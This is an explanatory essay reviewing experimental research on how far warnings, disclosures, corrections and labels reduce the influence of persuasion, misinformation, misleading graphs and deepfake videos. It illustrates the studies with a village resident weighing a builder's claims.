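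Even people who know the tactics may think that only others fall for them. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues called this the illusion of invulnerability and tried to remove it in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to tell legitimate authorities in advertisements, such as real experts talking about their own field, from illegitimate ones, such as actors dressed as experts.

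In their first experiment, this training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate ones more persuasive. In the second, students applied the lesson to advertisements they hadn't seen in training, and it still had an effect some days later, outside the laboratory. The students were learning to tell legitimate authorities from illegitimate ones. A warning of intent alone can't teach this, because an honest expert in an advertisement also intends to persuade.

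The third experiment tested whether students needed to accept that they were vulnerable themselves. Before the training, they looked at an advertisement with an illegitimate authority and said how convincing they found it. The researchers then had some students look back at their answers, and told them that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Other students only read that people like them are vulnerable. The demonstration produced the strongest resistance, and the written statement had little effect.

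The bias blind spot would explain this, since a student can exempt herself from a general statement about people like her more easily than she can dismiss an answer she wrote a minute ago. The students may also have been trying not to be caught out twice by the same experimenter, and the experiment can't show how long that motive would last.

### Practising the reply

Sagarin's students learned a rule for recognising bad appeals, whereas inoculation gives people the counterargument itself. People read a weakened argument against something they believe, and either read a refutation or are asked to write one, before they meet the argument at full strength. McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination.

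McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested it in 1961 on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, people who never read an attack on these beliefs rated them about 12.6 on average, and people who read one without preparation rated them about 6.6. People who had earlier dealt with refuted counterarguments rated them about 10.3 after the attack, which gives an R of (12.6 − 10.3)/(12.6 − 6.6), or 0.38. Reading arguments in favour of the beliefs beforehand protected them much less; the average was about 7.4 and R was 0.87. People who have only heard one side apparently gain more from seeing how an attack can be answered than from hearing their own side again.

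Those beliefs were unusually easy to undermine, since few people had ever had to defend them. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 later tests in 2010 and found a smaller advantage for inoculation. Inoculated people resisted persuasion better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read only supporting arguments by 0.22. The protection also covered arguments the preparation hadn't mentioned.

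According to inoculation theory, people prepare for a coming attack only if they feel threatened by it. But Albarracín and Karan report that protection in the meta-analysis was similar whatever the level of threat, and whether or not the issue mattered to people. The warning in an inoculation may therefore be less important than the practice it provides. The studies compared also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

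More recent research applies inoculation to false news, often by teaching people about common manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. A 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies by Chang Lu and colleagues found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and true information as slightly more credible, by 0.20, so they were better at telling the two apart. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues analysed 33 experiments and concluded that inoculation improved this ability without making people more sceptical overall. The earlier reanalysis of the Bad News game found instead that players mostly just became more inclined to call news false. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the 2025 analysis, helped to develop the game. Inoculations also vary in form, and texts or short videos may teach people to tell true news from false even if a game doesn't.

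The protection fades over time. Banas and Rains found no clear pattern in how the delay before the attack affected resistance, but few of their studies tested long delays. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 participants over time. Texts and videos could still protect people a month later, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson prolonged the protection.

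Inoculation is also persuasion, and people can be warned about it. In 2013 Banas and Gregory Miller inoculated people against a film promoting conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inoculation made the film less convincing, but it protected people less when they were first warned that the inoculation was an attempt to influence them.

### Messages tailored to the reader

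In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Fabio Carrella, Almog Simchon and colleagues showed people political advertisements that either matched or didn't match their personality, and told some of them that the advertisements had been targeted. People found the matching advertisements more persuasive even when they had been warned.

One likely reason is that the warning gave readers no position to argue against. A student who hears that a speaker wants compulsory exams can list the drawbacks of exams. A reader may learn that an advertisement was matched to her personality, but to correct for this she would need to know what it would otherwise have said and how much less she would have liked it. The matching version also has no obvious fault, since it just appeals to her. The experiments compared one advertisement with another, so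 they measured only the extra persuasion due to tailoring. A warning could still have made people less receptive to political advertising in general.

People can learn to recognise advertisements tailored to their personality. In a 2021 study, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked people to complete a short questionnaire about the personality trait that the advertisements targeted. This improved their accuracy in identifying advertisements aimed at people like them by up to 26 percentage points, but a description of the trait didn't help. As in Sagarin's demonstration, people seem to have needed information about themselves. The study didn't test whether those who recognised the targeting were less persuaded by it.

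How much protection people need is also unclear. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write political messages tailored to details such as each reader's age and political affiliation. The messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than untailored ones by the same model. They didn't tailor to personality, so their result doesn't contradict Carrella's, but it suggests that the advantage of tailoring is small or depends on how it is done.

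### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

The resident heard about the speaker's employer from a neighbour, but doctors, brokers and researchers often have to give such warnings about themselves, by disclosing that they stand to gain from their advice. In theory, the listener then discounts the advice by the right amount.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of warning in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators judged the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers who had a better view of the jar sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high estimates knew about that incentive.

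Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and estimators settled on about $14. When advisers were paid for high estimates and nobody disclosed this, they suggested about $20 and estimators answered about $17. With disclosure, advisers suggested about $24 and estimators answered about $18. Disclosure led estimators to go further below the advice, by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was also about $4 higher, so their estimates were still higher than without disclosure.

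The conflict of interest raised estimates by about $3 when it was secret and about $4 when it was disclosed, compared with pairs whose advisers were paid for accuracy. R was therefore above 1, even though people discounted the advice more after disclosure. Most experiments on warnings do not test this possibility, because they give everyone the same message, so nobody can respond to the warning by exaggerating.

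*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines why advisers do this. An adviser who expects listeners to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that disclosing his incentive entitles him to act on it, which psychologists call moral licensing. Either way, the disclosure may increase the bias that the listener has to correct for.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people choose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one. When the adviser disclosed that he would gain from that choice, people trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it. They worried that refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty, and some felt obliged to help the adviser once they knew his interest. The pressure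 eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

Later research shows that disclosure doesn't always backfire. In the coin experiment, advisers could not choose their incentives. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose, and those who would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one, which led to better advice. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure can reduce bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine, because it reminds advisers of their duty.

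Studies of professionals have also given mixed results. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Company funding made them less willing whether the trial was rigorous or sloppy. Some caution may be fair even for a rigorous trial, since a company can choose which trials to run and publish. In contrast, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found no effect on manuscript ratings when a medical journal showed randomly chosen peer reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest.

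In the last experiment of their 2011 paper, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore did find one way to help people correct better for biased advice, which was to show it side by side with unbiased advice. The comparison showed people roughly how large the bias was, which they had to guess when they had only the disclosure. The resident could make a similar comparison by reading an independent survey of the playing field along with the builder's.

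## When the message is remembered and the warning is not

The resident may hear the builder's talk in March and vote on the flats in June. By then she may still remember the claim that the flats would bring forty children to the village school, but not that the man who made it worked for the builder. Nothing in the claim itself will remind her, so her neighbour's warning can help in June only if she stored it with the claim in March and recalls it when she recalls the claim.

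A simple model shows what happens as memory fades. Let M be the share of an audience who still remember a claim, and W the share of those people who also remember the warning. Suppose the claim sways everyone who remembers it alone, and nobody who remembers the warning too. Its influence is then M among people who never had a warning and M(1 − W) among people who did, so R, the share that survives the warning, is 1 − W. With invented figures:

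| Time since the message | M | W | Influence despite the warning | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 90% | 90% | 9% | 0.1 |
| Three weeks | 60% | 30% | 42% | 0.7 |
| A year | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |

The claim sways most people after three weeks, when they have forgotten much of the warning but still remember most of the claim. After a year it sways hardly anyone, but only because hardly anyone remembers it. Many experiments on warnings measure judgements within an hour, when people still remember the warning well.

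### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza held that understanding a claim includes accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. If Spinoza was right, warnings are at a disadvantage, because anything that interrupts the rejection leaves the belief in place.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this with statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox". Each statement appeared for eight seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials people had to respond quickly to a tone, which distracted them from that word. The interruption made them more likely to think later that false statements were true, but not that true statements were false.

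Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, then used a task closer to a real decision. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe, people played the role of judge and read crime reports in which the colour of the print showed whether each statement was true or false. Some false statements made the crime look worse, and others made it look more excusable. Half the readers also had to watch a moving row of digits for the number 5.

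According to the essay site Read the Sequences, the distracted readers recommended 11.15 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they excused it. Readers without the extra task recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. The label reduced the effect of the false statements mainly when readers could pay attention to it.

These results fit Spinoza's account, but they can also be explained without it. Hardly anyone in the first experiment could have known what a tica was, so the word "false" was the only reason to doubt the statement. If the tone stopped participants from storing that word, they had to guess later, and "true" is a sensible guess because most of what people read is true. They may never have believed that a tica was a fox. The distracted judges may likewise have lost track of which statements to leave out.

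People seem to be much better at rejecting false statements when they know something about the subject. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found in *You don't have to believe* that readers with relevant knowledge rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. In another experiment, false sentences slowed people down when they had to answer "yes" to a different question, such as whether a word was spelled correctly. Nobody had asked them to judge whether the sentences were true, so they had apparently noticed the falsehoods without trying.

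Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's Error*, tested memory for the labels. People read trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Those who knew this in advance later remembered equally well which statements came from the reliable source and which came from the unreliable one, both after 20 minutes and after a week. This counts against the idea that people mark only falsehoods in memory and treat everything else as true, because memory for the two sources should then have differed.

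*Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of research on disbelief, similarly concludes that people have spontaneous ways of rejecting information. So belief probably isn't an automatic part of understanding. But Gilbert's experiments still describe a common situation, in which someone reads an unfamiliar claim with a label but no explanation, and can rely only on her memory of the label to judge it.

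### The continued influence effect

Readers can also remember that a statement was false and still rely on it, which is called the continued influence effect. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a story about a warehouse fire. They first read that volatile materials carelessly stored in a closet had caused the fire, and later that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but some still used the volatile materials to explain why the fire was so fierce, or thought the insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues discuss a better-known case in *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012), the persistent false belief that childhood vaccines cause autism.

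Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether a warning before the story would help. They gave 125 psychology students 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people returning to a nursing home. For all but one group, the eleventh message included a police statement that the passengers were not elderly. After 15 minutes of unrelated work, the students answered questions such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out, and a scorer counted their references to old age.

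One group first read a general warning that "the media sometimes does not check facts before publishing". Another read what the researchers called a specific warning. It described the continued influence effect, using the examples of jurors who use inadmissible evidence and people who still believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, and included a request not to rely on outdated information. Despite its name, the specific warning didn't identify anything in the story as false, and readers learned what was false only from the retraction.

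A further group read no warning, but the retraction gave them an alternative: the passengers were college hockey players coming home from a victory party. In a second experiment, 42 students got both the specific warning and the hockey players. The results were:

| What readers received | References to old age (out of 20) | Share of the uncorrected influence |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | 1 |
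| Retraction only | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| Retraction and general warning | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Retraction and specific warning | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Retraction with an alternative | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Retraction, specific warning and alternative (second experiment) | 1.04 | 0.22 |

The last row compares 1.04 with the 4.64 references made by students in the second experiment who read the specific warning but no retraction. The shares also rest on the assumption that readers who had never heard about elderly passengers would make no references to old age. Readers told from the start that the passengers were hockey players made none, but that baseline may be too low. Someone who knew nothing about the passengers might well guess that they were frail, since even the uninjured ones couldn't climb the embankment. If so, the true shares are somewhat smaller.

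Neither the retraction alone nor the retraction with the general warning reliably reduced the references. But about a quarter of the students who had read a retraction couldn't remember it. Among those who could, the general warning made a significant difference. A general warning may help people use a correction they have noticed without helping them notice it.

Warned students wrote as much as the others and remembered just as many unrelated facts, so they hadn't simply become cautious about everything. Disbelief in the correction doesn't seem to explain the remaining influence. Ecker and colleagues asked 17 students in the combined group whether they had believed the correction. The ten who had believed it averaged 1.30 references to old age, and the seven who doubted it averaged 1.29. These groups are tiny, but studies rarely check whether people ignore warnings because they don't accept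 them.

An alternative may help so much because people build a picture of an event and dislike leaving a gap in it. Without the elderly passengers, the reader no longer knows why the rescue was so slow, whereas drunk hockey players would explain it. The alternative apparently has to be supplied with the story. In a 1999 experiment, Johnson and Seifert asked readers to think up other causes themselves, and this didn't make the retraction work any better. Earlier researchers had also tried wording the retraction more clearly, repeating it, explaining how the error arose and telling people to read carefully, without success.

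Another explanation is that memory fails at the moment of judgement. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the false claim and its correction as competing, with the effect occurring when the claim comes to mind and the correction doesn't. Both explanations can be true. Ecker and colleagues favour a version in which the detailed warning prompts readers to mark the old information as outdated when they reach the retraction, and to check for that mark when they answer.

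Even when people successfully correct for misleading information, they may do so only in the judgement that prompted the correction. Yaacov Schul and Frieda Manzury found in 1990 that mock jurors could set aside invalid testimony when they judged a defendant's guilt, but not when they judged how aggressive he was. Evidence about impressions of people is less consistent. *Did he or didn't he?* describes studies on both sides, and suggests that a retracted accusation keeps affecting impressions mainly when it fits with everything else people know about the person.

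Estimates of the average effect vary widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the remaining influence of the false claim was a correlation of 0.05, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation and barely distinguishable from zero. The influence was larger when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, and when the correction came late.

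*Debunking* (Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, 2017) had found a much larger remaining effect. In its meta-analysis of 52 samples, people who had read a false claim and its correction still differed from people who had read neither by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Uncorrected claims had moved people by between 2.41 and 3.08 standard deviations, so R was very roughly a third, although the two ranges don't come from exactly the same samples. The two meta-analyses drew on different studies, and the effect is about as strong as it gets when an invented story gives readers a single cause. The low estimate is probably a better guide to corrections in general, and the high one to corrections that leave a story unexplained.

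### Warnings before and after

Misleading details can affect people who witnessed an event as well as people who read about it in a story. In experiments that Elizabeth Loftus began in the 1970s, people watched a traffic accident and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign where there had been a stop sign. Some later remembered seeing the yield sign. Ecker and colleagues report that warnings given before the misleading question reduce this error, and that studies of later warnings had given mixed results.

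Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay (2014) combined the studies of later warnings in *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect* and found that, on average, the warnings cut the effect of the misleading details to less than half. The warnings worked especially well when the researchers explained how and why they had misled people, which Blank and Launay call enlightenment.

This success is possible because a witness who learns that a question was misleading can search her own memory of the street and may find the stop sign there. Someone who has only read a trivia claim twice has no better memory to fall back on, so late general warnings do almost nothing against the truth effect. Witnesses who are careful at the time also have less to correct later. *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* reports that people who followed an instruction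 to read slowly resisted the misleading details better, and slow readers were more likely to notice that the details didn't match what they remembered.

The value of an early warning is clearest in a simpler task that has no misleading message. People study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and about half of them later recall the word "sleep", which wasn't on it. In one 1996 experiment, people still recalled the missing word up to 32% of the time after studying and recalling the same list five times.

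Explaining the trick before people see the list reliably reduces the error, while explaining it afterwards helps less. Someone who knows the trick can work out while she studies that "sleep" is the missing word, and remember that it wasn't there. This fits the finding that warnings help mainly with lists whose missing word is easy to guess. If she is warned only after the list, "sleep" already feels familiar, and she can't identify which familiar words are false just from knowing that some are.

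Most of these studies found that warnings reduced false memories without reducing memory for the real words, so people became more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. This discernment takes effort, however. Late warnings were more helpful to people with a large working memory, the capacity to hold and use several things in mind at once, and less helpful to older people.

Stories with retracted facts fall somewhere between these tasks. A reader who is warned before the minibus story can't mark the detail that the passengers were elderly as false when she first reads it, because nothing yet suggests that it is. She can only be ready to mark it when the retraction arrives. This may be why a correction can work better than preparation in this setting. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that refuting false information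 after people had read it generally worked better than preparing them for it, although both helped. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that inoculating people beforehand reduced the continued influence effect.

### The sleeper effect

The effect of persuasion usually fades, but in 1949 Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported a case where it grew. American soldiers had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War, and it had a larger effect on their opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues called this the sleeper effect. They suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, and had later forgotten to discount it.

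Later experiments by Hovland's group compared trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Messages from trustworthy sources lost influence over time, while those from untrustworthy sources kept theirs or gained slightly. But people could still name the untrustworthy source when the researchers asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that the effect can occur when people stop connecting the source with the message, even if they still remember the source. If someone asked the resident in June who employed the speaker, she might answer instantly, and still not think of him when she thinks about the school.

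In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets in which people received a persuasive message along with a reason to distrust it. They distinguished two patterns. In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement with the message rises over time by more than among people who never received it. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement merely holds up better than for a message from a trusted source.

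On average they found only the relative kind. Agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations both among people who had a reason to distrust the message and among people who had received no message. It fell by 0.21 among people who had heard the message from a trusted source. The discount therefore shrank because the trusted message lost influence, not because the distrusted one gained it. Either way, the difference a warning makes between two audiences shrinks over time.

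An absolute effect did appear under particular conditions. The figures below are the average changes in agreement over time, in standard deviations, among people with a reason to distrust the message:

| Audience or message | Reason came before the message | Reason came after it |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic of little personal consequence | −0.01 | 0.09 |
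| Topic of high personal consequence | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Low or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High knowledge of the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Agreement rose clearly over time only when people were willing and able to think about the message and learned afterwards that they should distrust it. They had already taken in the arguments properly by then, so they remembered them. People who learned the reason for distrust first could take it into account as they read. Careful readers are therefore the most likely to drift back towards agreement after a late warning.

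The rebound was also larger when the warning had worked well at first, because the more of a message's influence a warning suppresses, the more can return later. The rise was 0.22 after statements that the message was false, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Part of this difference was due to timing, because the statements always came after the message. When the untrustworthy source also came after the message, the rise was 0.09.

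Memory seems to matter in the way Hovland expected. Across the 11 data sets with the relevant figures, the effect was larger when fewer people recalled the reason for distrust. In experiments by Charles Gruder and colleagues in 1978, no more than 6% of people recalled it at the later test. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the group with a reason for distrust, so each result on its own is weak evidence, but the pattern across experiments is fairly consistent.

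Some of this later persuasion is reasonable. A good argument about traffic or school places is still good after the listener forgets who made it, and she may have discounted it too heavily at the start. But when she accepted a claim on the speaker's word, forgetting who the speaker was removes her reason to doubt it.

### "False" remembered as "true"

Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and colleagues reported a more alarming kind of forgetting in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005). In one of their two experiments, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, adults aged 18 to 25 and 71 to 86 read health and medical claims for five seconds each. The word "true" or "false" then appeared for a second and a half. Some claims and their labels appeared once and others three times.

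Half an hour later, repetition had helped the older adults remember which claims were false. But after three days, the more often they had seen a claim with the word "false", the more likely they were to remember it as true. They didn't show the same tendency to remember true claims as false. Skurnik and colleagues attributed the mistakes to the claims still feeling familiar after people had forgotten the labels.

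The finding is one source of the worry that corrections backfire, but it has not held up well as a general rule. In *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick looked for the same danger using false claims that people were unlikely to have met before. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, those who read a correction were generally no more inclined to believe the claim a week later than those who had read neither the claim nor the correction.

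*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that people relied less on retracted information, and remembered the correction better, when the correction explicitly reminded them of that information. A reminder repeats the old claim beside the new one, so the reader can see that they conflict and remember them together.

None of this work repeats the original experiment exactly, and a successful direct replication with people in their seventies and eighties is hard to find. Older adults may well forget labels sooner. But the solid evidence shows only that people forget a label and return to their earlier opinion, which is a much smaller problem than becoming more convinced because of the label. The 2005 labels also gave people unusually little to remember, just a single word on a screen.

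### Errors learned from stories

Readers know that fiction is made up, but they still learn information from it, including false information. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) tried to prevent this in *Learning Errors From Fiction*. Students read short stories that contained false statements about the world and later answered general knowledge questions. For instance, a character might call the Atlantic the largest ocean, and a student might then give that answer.

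Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference to how many of the errors they repeated. Marsh and Fazio wondered whether following the plot left students too little attention for checking facts, so they tried simpler stories, but these didn't help either. Students repeated fewer errors when they were asked to press a key each time they noticed one, though they still repeated some.

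An early warning worked better in Jalbert and colleagues' study, which used a list of trivia, perhaps because readers are more likely to consider each claim when it stands alone than when they have a story to follow. The key gave readers who had been warned once a small task to do at every sentence, much like asking people to judge each headline as they read it.

### Which warnings last

In *Nevertheless, Partisanship Persisted* (2021), Rebekah Grady, Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus tested warnings on false political headlines with 541 people. A warning shown before the headline worked very well at first. Two weeks later, people saw the headlines again without warnings, and belief was high in every group, including those who had earlier known the stories were false. The warning before the headline kept only a small advantage over the other versions.

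Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) varied the timing more directly in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*. Their 2,683 participants saw the word "true" or "false" just before, during or just after each headline, and rated the headlines a week later without the labels. People who had seen the labels after each headline misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than people who had seen no labels. The reduction was 8.6% for labels shown with the headline and 5.7% for labels shown before it.

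This can be consistent with the sleeper effect, in which late warnings fade most, because that effect measures how much influence a warning loses over time. A warning can lose much of its influence and still improve people's final judgements. The materials also differ. A persuasive message contains arguments that remain convincing by themselves, while a headline is a bare claim, and a label straight after it tells readers whether the claim is true just after they have wondered about it.

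As with repeated claims, a general warning has to come early, but a label on a particular claim can come right after it, and the label's effect may last longer because of that timing.

An explanation should last longer than a bare label because it gives people a replacement to remember, such as the hockey players. But Ecker and colleagues tested their students after only 15 minutes, so the evidence for longer periods is weaker than it looks. First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation* cautions that even detailed corrections can wear off within a week.

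If people are likely to forget a warning, someone can repeat it at the moment of decision. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953 by reminding some people of an untrustworthy source just before measuring their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded and rose by 0.11 among those who weren't. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Still, a reminder avoids the resident's difficulty in June, because she no longer has to recall the speaker's employer on her own.

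## Misleading graphs and fabricated videos

In June the resident has to remember who employed the speaker, whereas someone looking at a misleading graph has all the information she needs in front of her. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri reproduce a bar chart that Fox News aired, comparing the top US income tax rate at the time, 35%, with the 39.6% that would apply if George W. Bush's tax cuts expired. The chart showed both figures, but its vertical axis began at 34% instead of zero.

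The first bar was therefore 1 unit tall and the second 5.6 units, although the tax rate would have risen by only 4.6 points on 35, or about 13%. Edward Tufte, a well-known writer on graphs, measures this kind of exaggeration by dividing the increase that a graphic shows by the increase in the data. He calls the result the lie factor. If a is the smaller value, b the larger one and c the point where the axis begins, the lie factor is

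[(b − a)/(a − c)] ÷ [(b − a)/a] = a/(a − c)

For the tax chart, this comes to 35/(35 − 34), or 35. It would have been about 2.3 if the axis had started at 20%, and 1, meaning no exaggeration, if the axis had started at zero.

A viewer can do this calculation from the numbers on the chart and find out which way the bars mislead her and by exactly how much. People who corrected too little for a random number, or too much for a word flashed on a screen, had to guess the size of the influence. If having to guess were all that kept people from correcting accurately, a warning about truncated axes should work very well.

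### Explaining the cut axis

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a warning reduced the effect of misleading bar graphs but didn't remove it. In its five studies, people judged the difference between bars to be larger when the axis didn't start at zero, and 83.5% of all participants showed this effect. The warning was a thorough explanation of truncated axes, given just before people rated the graphs.

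Yang and colleagues found that people's graph literacy didn't predict how strongly a cut axis affected them. Doctoral students in both quantitative subjects and the humanities showed the effect. Without a warning, the quantitative students resisted it slightly better, so perhaps the others mostly learned from the warning what these students already knew.

Part of the difficulty may lie in what people have to judge. Long and Kay (2024) found that cutting the axis didn't make people worse at comparing bars or estimating the difference in their lengths, but that some cuts are very likely to impair judgements of relative growth. This makes sense because a viewer can read the 4.6-point rise off the tax chart wherever the axis begins, but has to account for the 34 points the chart leaves out to see that the rise is 13%.

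Correll and colleagues tested whether a visible mark at the cut would remind people to do this. They showed people charts with a break in the axis and charts whose bars faded out to show that part of the scale was missing, then asked them to rate how severe or important the differences were on a five-point scale. Even with these marks, people gave higher ratings when more of the scale was cut off. The same happened with line charts, which many design guides exempt from the rule that axes should start at zero.

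A severity rating has no correct answer, though, and starting an axis at zero can sometimes mislead too. Correll and colleagues also reproduce a chart, tweeted by the magazine National Review, that plots average global temperature on an axis from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. On that scale, more than a century of warming looks like a flat line. Tableau (2020), the software company where Correll worked, gives the example of body temperature, where 37°C is normal and 38°C is a fever. Bars starting at zero would make the two look almost the same.

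So a viewer who knows nothing else about the figures may reasonably take the choice of axis as a hint about which differences matter. If so, some of the truncation effect in these experiments isn't a mistake, and people may do better with graphs on subjects they know something about. Driessen, Vos and colleagues give this idea some support in *Misleading graphs in context*. In their randomised trial with line charts, the truncated axis was less misleading than expected.

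Correcting the graph itself also seems promising. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* reports a survey of 130 young adults in vocational education, in which graph corrections reduced the misleading effect. Afterwards, new graphs with the same fault also misled the students less. A graph redrawn from zero saves viewers from working out the correction themselves, much as unbiased advice helped people guessing the value of a jar of coins.

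### Fabricated confessions

A viewer who learns that a filmed confession is fabricated should ignore it when deciding a question of fact, which requires no calculation. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether people can ignore such videos.

In the first, 175 Americans watched a one-minute video that looked secretly filmed in a bar. A fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. For 75 viewers, the researchers had swapped the actor's face for another man's, and these viewers received a specific warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake. The other 100, the control group, couldn't hear the incriminating words over the noise of a slot machine. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 for "definitely not" to 3 for "definitely yes", with "impossible to say" in the middle.

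The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Among the warned viewers, 53% thought Carter guilty and cited something in the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group. Only 13% gave the warning as their sole reason for saying he was not guilty or that it was impossible to tell. Warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office. Because nobody saw the fabricated video without a warning, this experiment can't show what share of its influence remained.

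The second experiment can. It divided 275 people into seven groups: the control group and six others, who saw either the fabricated video or the real one (with the original actor's face) after no warning, a general warning or a specific one. People also rated, on the same scale, whether the video was a deepfake. The control group averaged −0.29 for guilt and 0.00 for fakeness. The other averages were:

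| Warning | Guilt, fabricated video | Guilt, real video | Fakeness, fabricated video | Fakeness, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

R is (0.73 + 0.29)/(2.14 + 0.29) = 0.42 for the general warning and (0.62 + 0.29)/(2.14 + 0.29) = 0.37 for the specific warning. About two fifths of the video's influence therefore remained after either warning.

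These shares are imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Even if the unwarned effect is exactly 2.43 points, the 95% interval for the specific warning's R runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. The shares also depend on the measure. Clark and Lewandowsky counted the people who thought Carter guilty and gave what they saw in the video as the reason. These people made up 86.5% of the group given no warning, 62.5% of those given the general warning, 47.1% of those given the specific warning and 10.4% of the control group. By this count, R is 0.68 for the general warning and 0.48 for the specific one.

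The count also suggests that the average describes few individual viewers. If 47% of those given the specific warning had responded like unwarned viewers, and the rest like the control group, their average guilt rating would have been about 0.85, not far from the actual 0.62. So perhaps some people disregarded the confession after the warning while others went on using it.

### Doubt without disbelief

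The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, yet it didn't make people any more likely to think that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that it made people uncertain about video in general. It may also have led people to consider that this video could be fake while they were judging Carter's guilt, without giving them any reason to decide whether it was. People who got no warning seem not to have considered this when judging him. They were nearly sure that he was guilty, but undecided when asked directly whether the video was a deepfake.

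The warnings also made people doubt the real confession. The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the real video by 0.69 points, and the specific warning, which was false in this case, lowered them by 0.89. A guilty official could benefit from the same doubt by calling a genuine recording a deepfake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes, and say that anyone who labels a particular video as fake should be certain that it is.

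The study's own figures make the case against general warnings less clear. Guilt ratings for the real and fabricated videos differed by only 0.04 points without a warning, but by 0.76 with the general warning and 0.67 with the specific one. The warned groups therefore distinguished between the videos better than the unwarned groups did. This may be due to chance, since the analysis found no reliable evidence that the warnings affected the two videos differently. But the figures don't suggest that the general warning made people distrust everything equally.

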